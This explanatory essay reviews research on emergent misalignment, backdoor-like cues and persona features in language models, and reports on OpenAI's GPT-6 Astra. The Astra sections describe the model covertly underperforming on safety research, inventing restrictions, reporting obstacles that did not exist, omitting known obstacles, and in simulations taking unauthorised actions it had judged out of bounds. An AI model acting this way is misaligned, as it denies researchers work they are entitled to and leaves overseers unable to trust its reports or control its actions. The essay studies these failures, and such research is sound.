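Training a model on bad advice makes it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than training it on bad code does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found this effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice in each of eight areas, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, but not after training on correct advice. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. They also produced the effect by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it examples of wrong answers.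 *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 26.8% of cases after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

But misalignment does not always spread this way. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with 12 openly available models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently more misaligned than their copies. Three others were more misaligned in one of two runs. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

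This suggests that a model can learn the narrow task without the broad malice, but further training favours the broad version. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) describes supporting research in which the general solution was more stable than the narrow one and fitted the training data better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the data as well while behaving better.

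### Cues that bring the misbehaviour back

Developers seem to have several ways to prevent or reverse the spread of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it on about 200 harmless examples. If this generalises, a little good behaviour spreads as readily as bad, which is good news. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that models recovered almost immediately, but attributes this largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

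More seriously, models can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. Dubiński and colleagues asked models the standard questions with and without a cue that created this resemblance. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For models trained on code requested for teaching, it was a note that the user was preparing a class.

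| Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The third row is fairly reassuring, because harmless training afterwards removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. The first two rows are not reassuring, because a developer who accidentally included some bad data among much more good data might get a clean test result from a model that still misbehaves in one kind of conversation.

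The cue can also be a topic. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none were when the user was bored on a road trip. The cues here were easy to guess because the experimenters had chosen the bad data. Developers who don't know what bad data they have would not know which cues to test.

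### Evidence that intended values carry over

Training in good behaviour can also carry over to situations outside its examples. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a short list of general principles before acting, including one against strategic deception. Covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, then fell roughly 30-fold, according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*. Some serious failures remained, and the models often detected that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not extend to ordinary use.

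Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, are harder to reconcile. OpenAI built a test around an earlier incident in which its agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Without the usual safeguards, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model never did.

But the British government's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend in its own simulations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute cautions that the model ran without its standard safeguards and may have recognised that it was in a simulation. Even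 so, both tests measured whether a model stays within its authorised limits, and a developer who had seen only the first would have concluded that Astra did so more reliably than Sol.

### A model that worked less hard on safety research

OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) reports a stranger result from the same model. In August, OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when Astra helped with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

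To test this, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

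A lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the technical work was the same. Open refusals explain little of it, because the gap was still 5 percentage points without them. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed runs in which the model decided in its written reasoning to hold back help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. The doubt and the poor work are associated, but the same features of a task might cause both.

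OpenAI says the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Many of these tasks looked harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring, and an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no strategy to obstruct safety research in the model's reasoning, though it could not rule out motives the model didn't write down.

If caution is the cause, an intended value did carry over to new situations, but it also affected work meant to prevent harm. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who objects that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. This seems right, because caution might explain why the model did less but not why it kept quiet about it.

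OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and one automatic grader scored quietly holding back higher than refusing or doing the whole job. One set of fine-tuning examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting the changes those examples had made to the network's weights removed the gap, but further experiments didn't show that the examples alone had produced it. Incomplete reports have continued. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the models released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

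### Do models choose a character?

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) offers one explanation for several of these results. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so on this view, training on such code makes a malicious character more likely, along with its other traits. Someone who gives the same code to a teacher who asked for it need not be malicious, which would explain the control result.

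The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that change models' internal activations. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that they associate with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four other models and could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single pattern. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

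The theory is less good at explaining what triggers a character. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the behaviour implies less about the Assistant's character. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to examples that would otherwise lead GPT-4.1 to give its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction. They did so nearly every time when given the training instruction, and at substantial rates even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A model that chose its character only by the meaning of the instruction should not do this, so similar wording must have mattered too.

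The full version of Anthropic's post leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains. It also recommends adding stories about good AI systems to training data, but changing the data a model first learns from may not be enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues on four models, each first trained on a different selection of data. All four became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best before it.

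### Which results did anyone predict?

A theory that predicted a result gives much more reason for confidence in a new system than one that explained it afterwards. Goal misgeneralisation was predicted, at least as a possibility. Matthew Barnett suggested the game of keys and chests in 2019 to show a learned goal diverging from the intended one, and Evan Hubinger proposed the maze with cheese. Langosco and colleagues later built both and saw the failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems also gave a reason to expect that training against high regret would help, and it usually did.

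Predictions about language models have been worse. Intelligibberish reports that AI safety experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before the results were known. The persona selection model came out about a year after the discovery, so its ability to explain the result counts little in its favour. The idea behind it has done somewhat better. Betley and colleagues had suggested that the teaching control worked because the code no longer implied malice. If so, inoculation prompting should work too, and on standard questions it mostly does. But the idea gave no reason to expect that an instruction with the opposite meaning could bring the behaviour back.

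People had foreseen the general danger in the Astra case, since Mowshowitz notes that several groups had been looking for AI systems that sabotage safety research. But they were mostly worried about a model with bad aims of its own, and the leading explanation is that this model had too many scruples. The theory of personas wouldn't have settled beforehand how the model would behave either, since a conscientious character might refuse openly, while an anxious one might do a poor job and keep quiet.

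Measurements inside a model may give earlier warning than theories about its character. Wang and colleagues' toxic pattern sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the model's sampled answers did. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This is close to what a developer needs, though the developer still has to think of the questions.

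*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that rival explanations of emergent misalignment are also hard to compare, because researchers have supported each one with different models, data and training methods. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs every harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Before anyone trains the next model, supporters of each explanation could record which of the eight they expect to increase.
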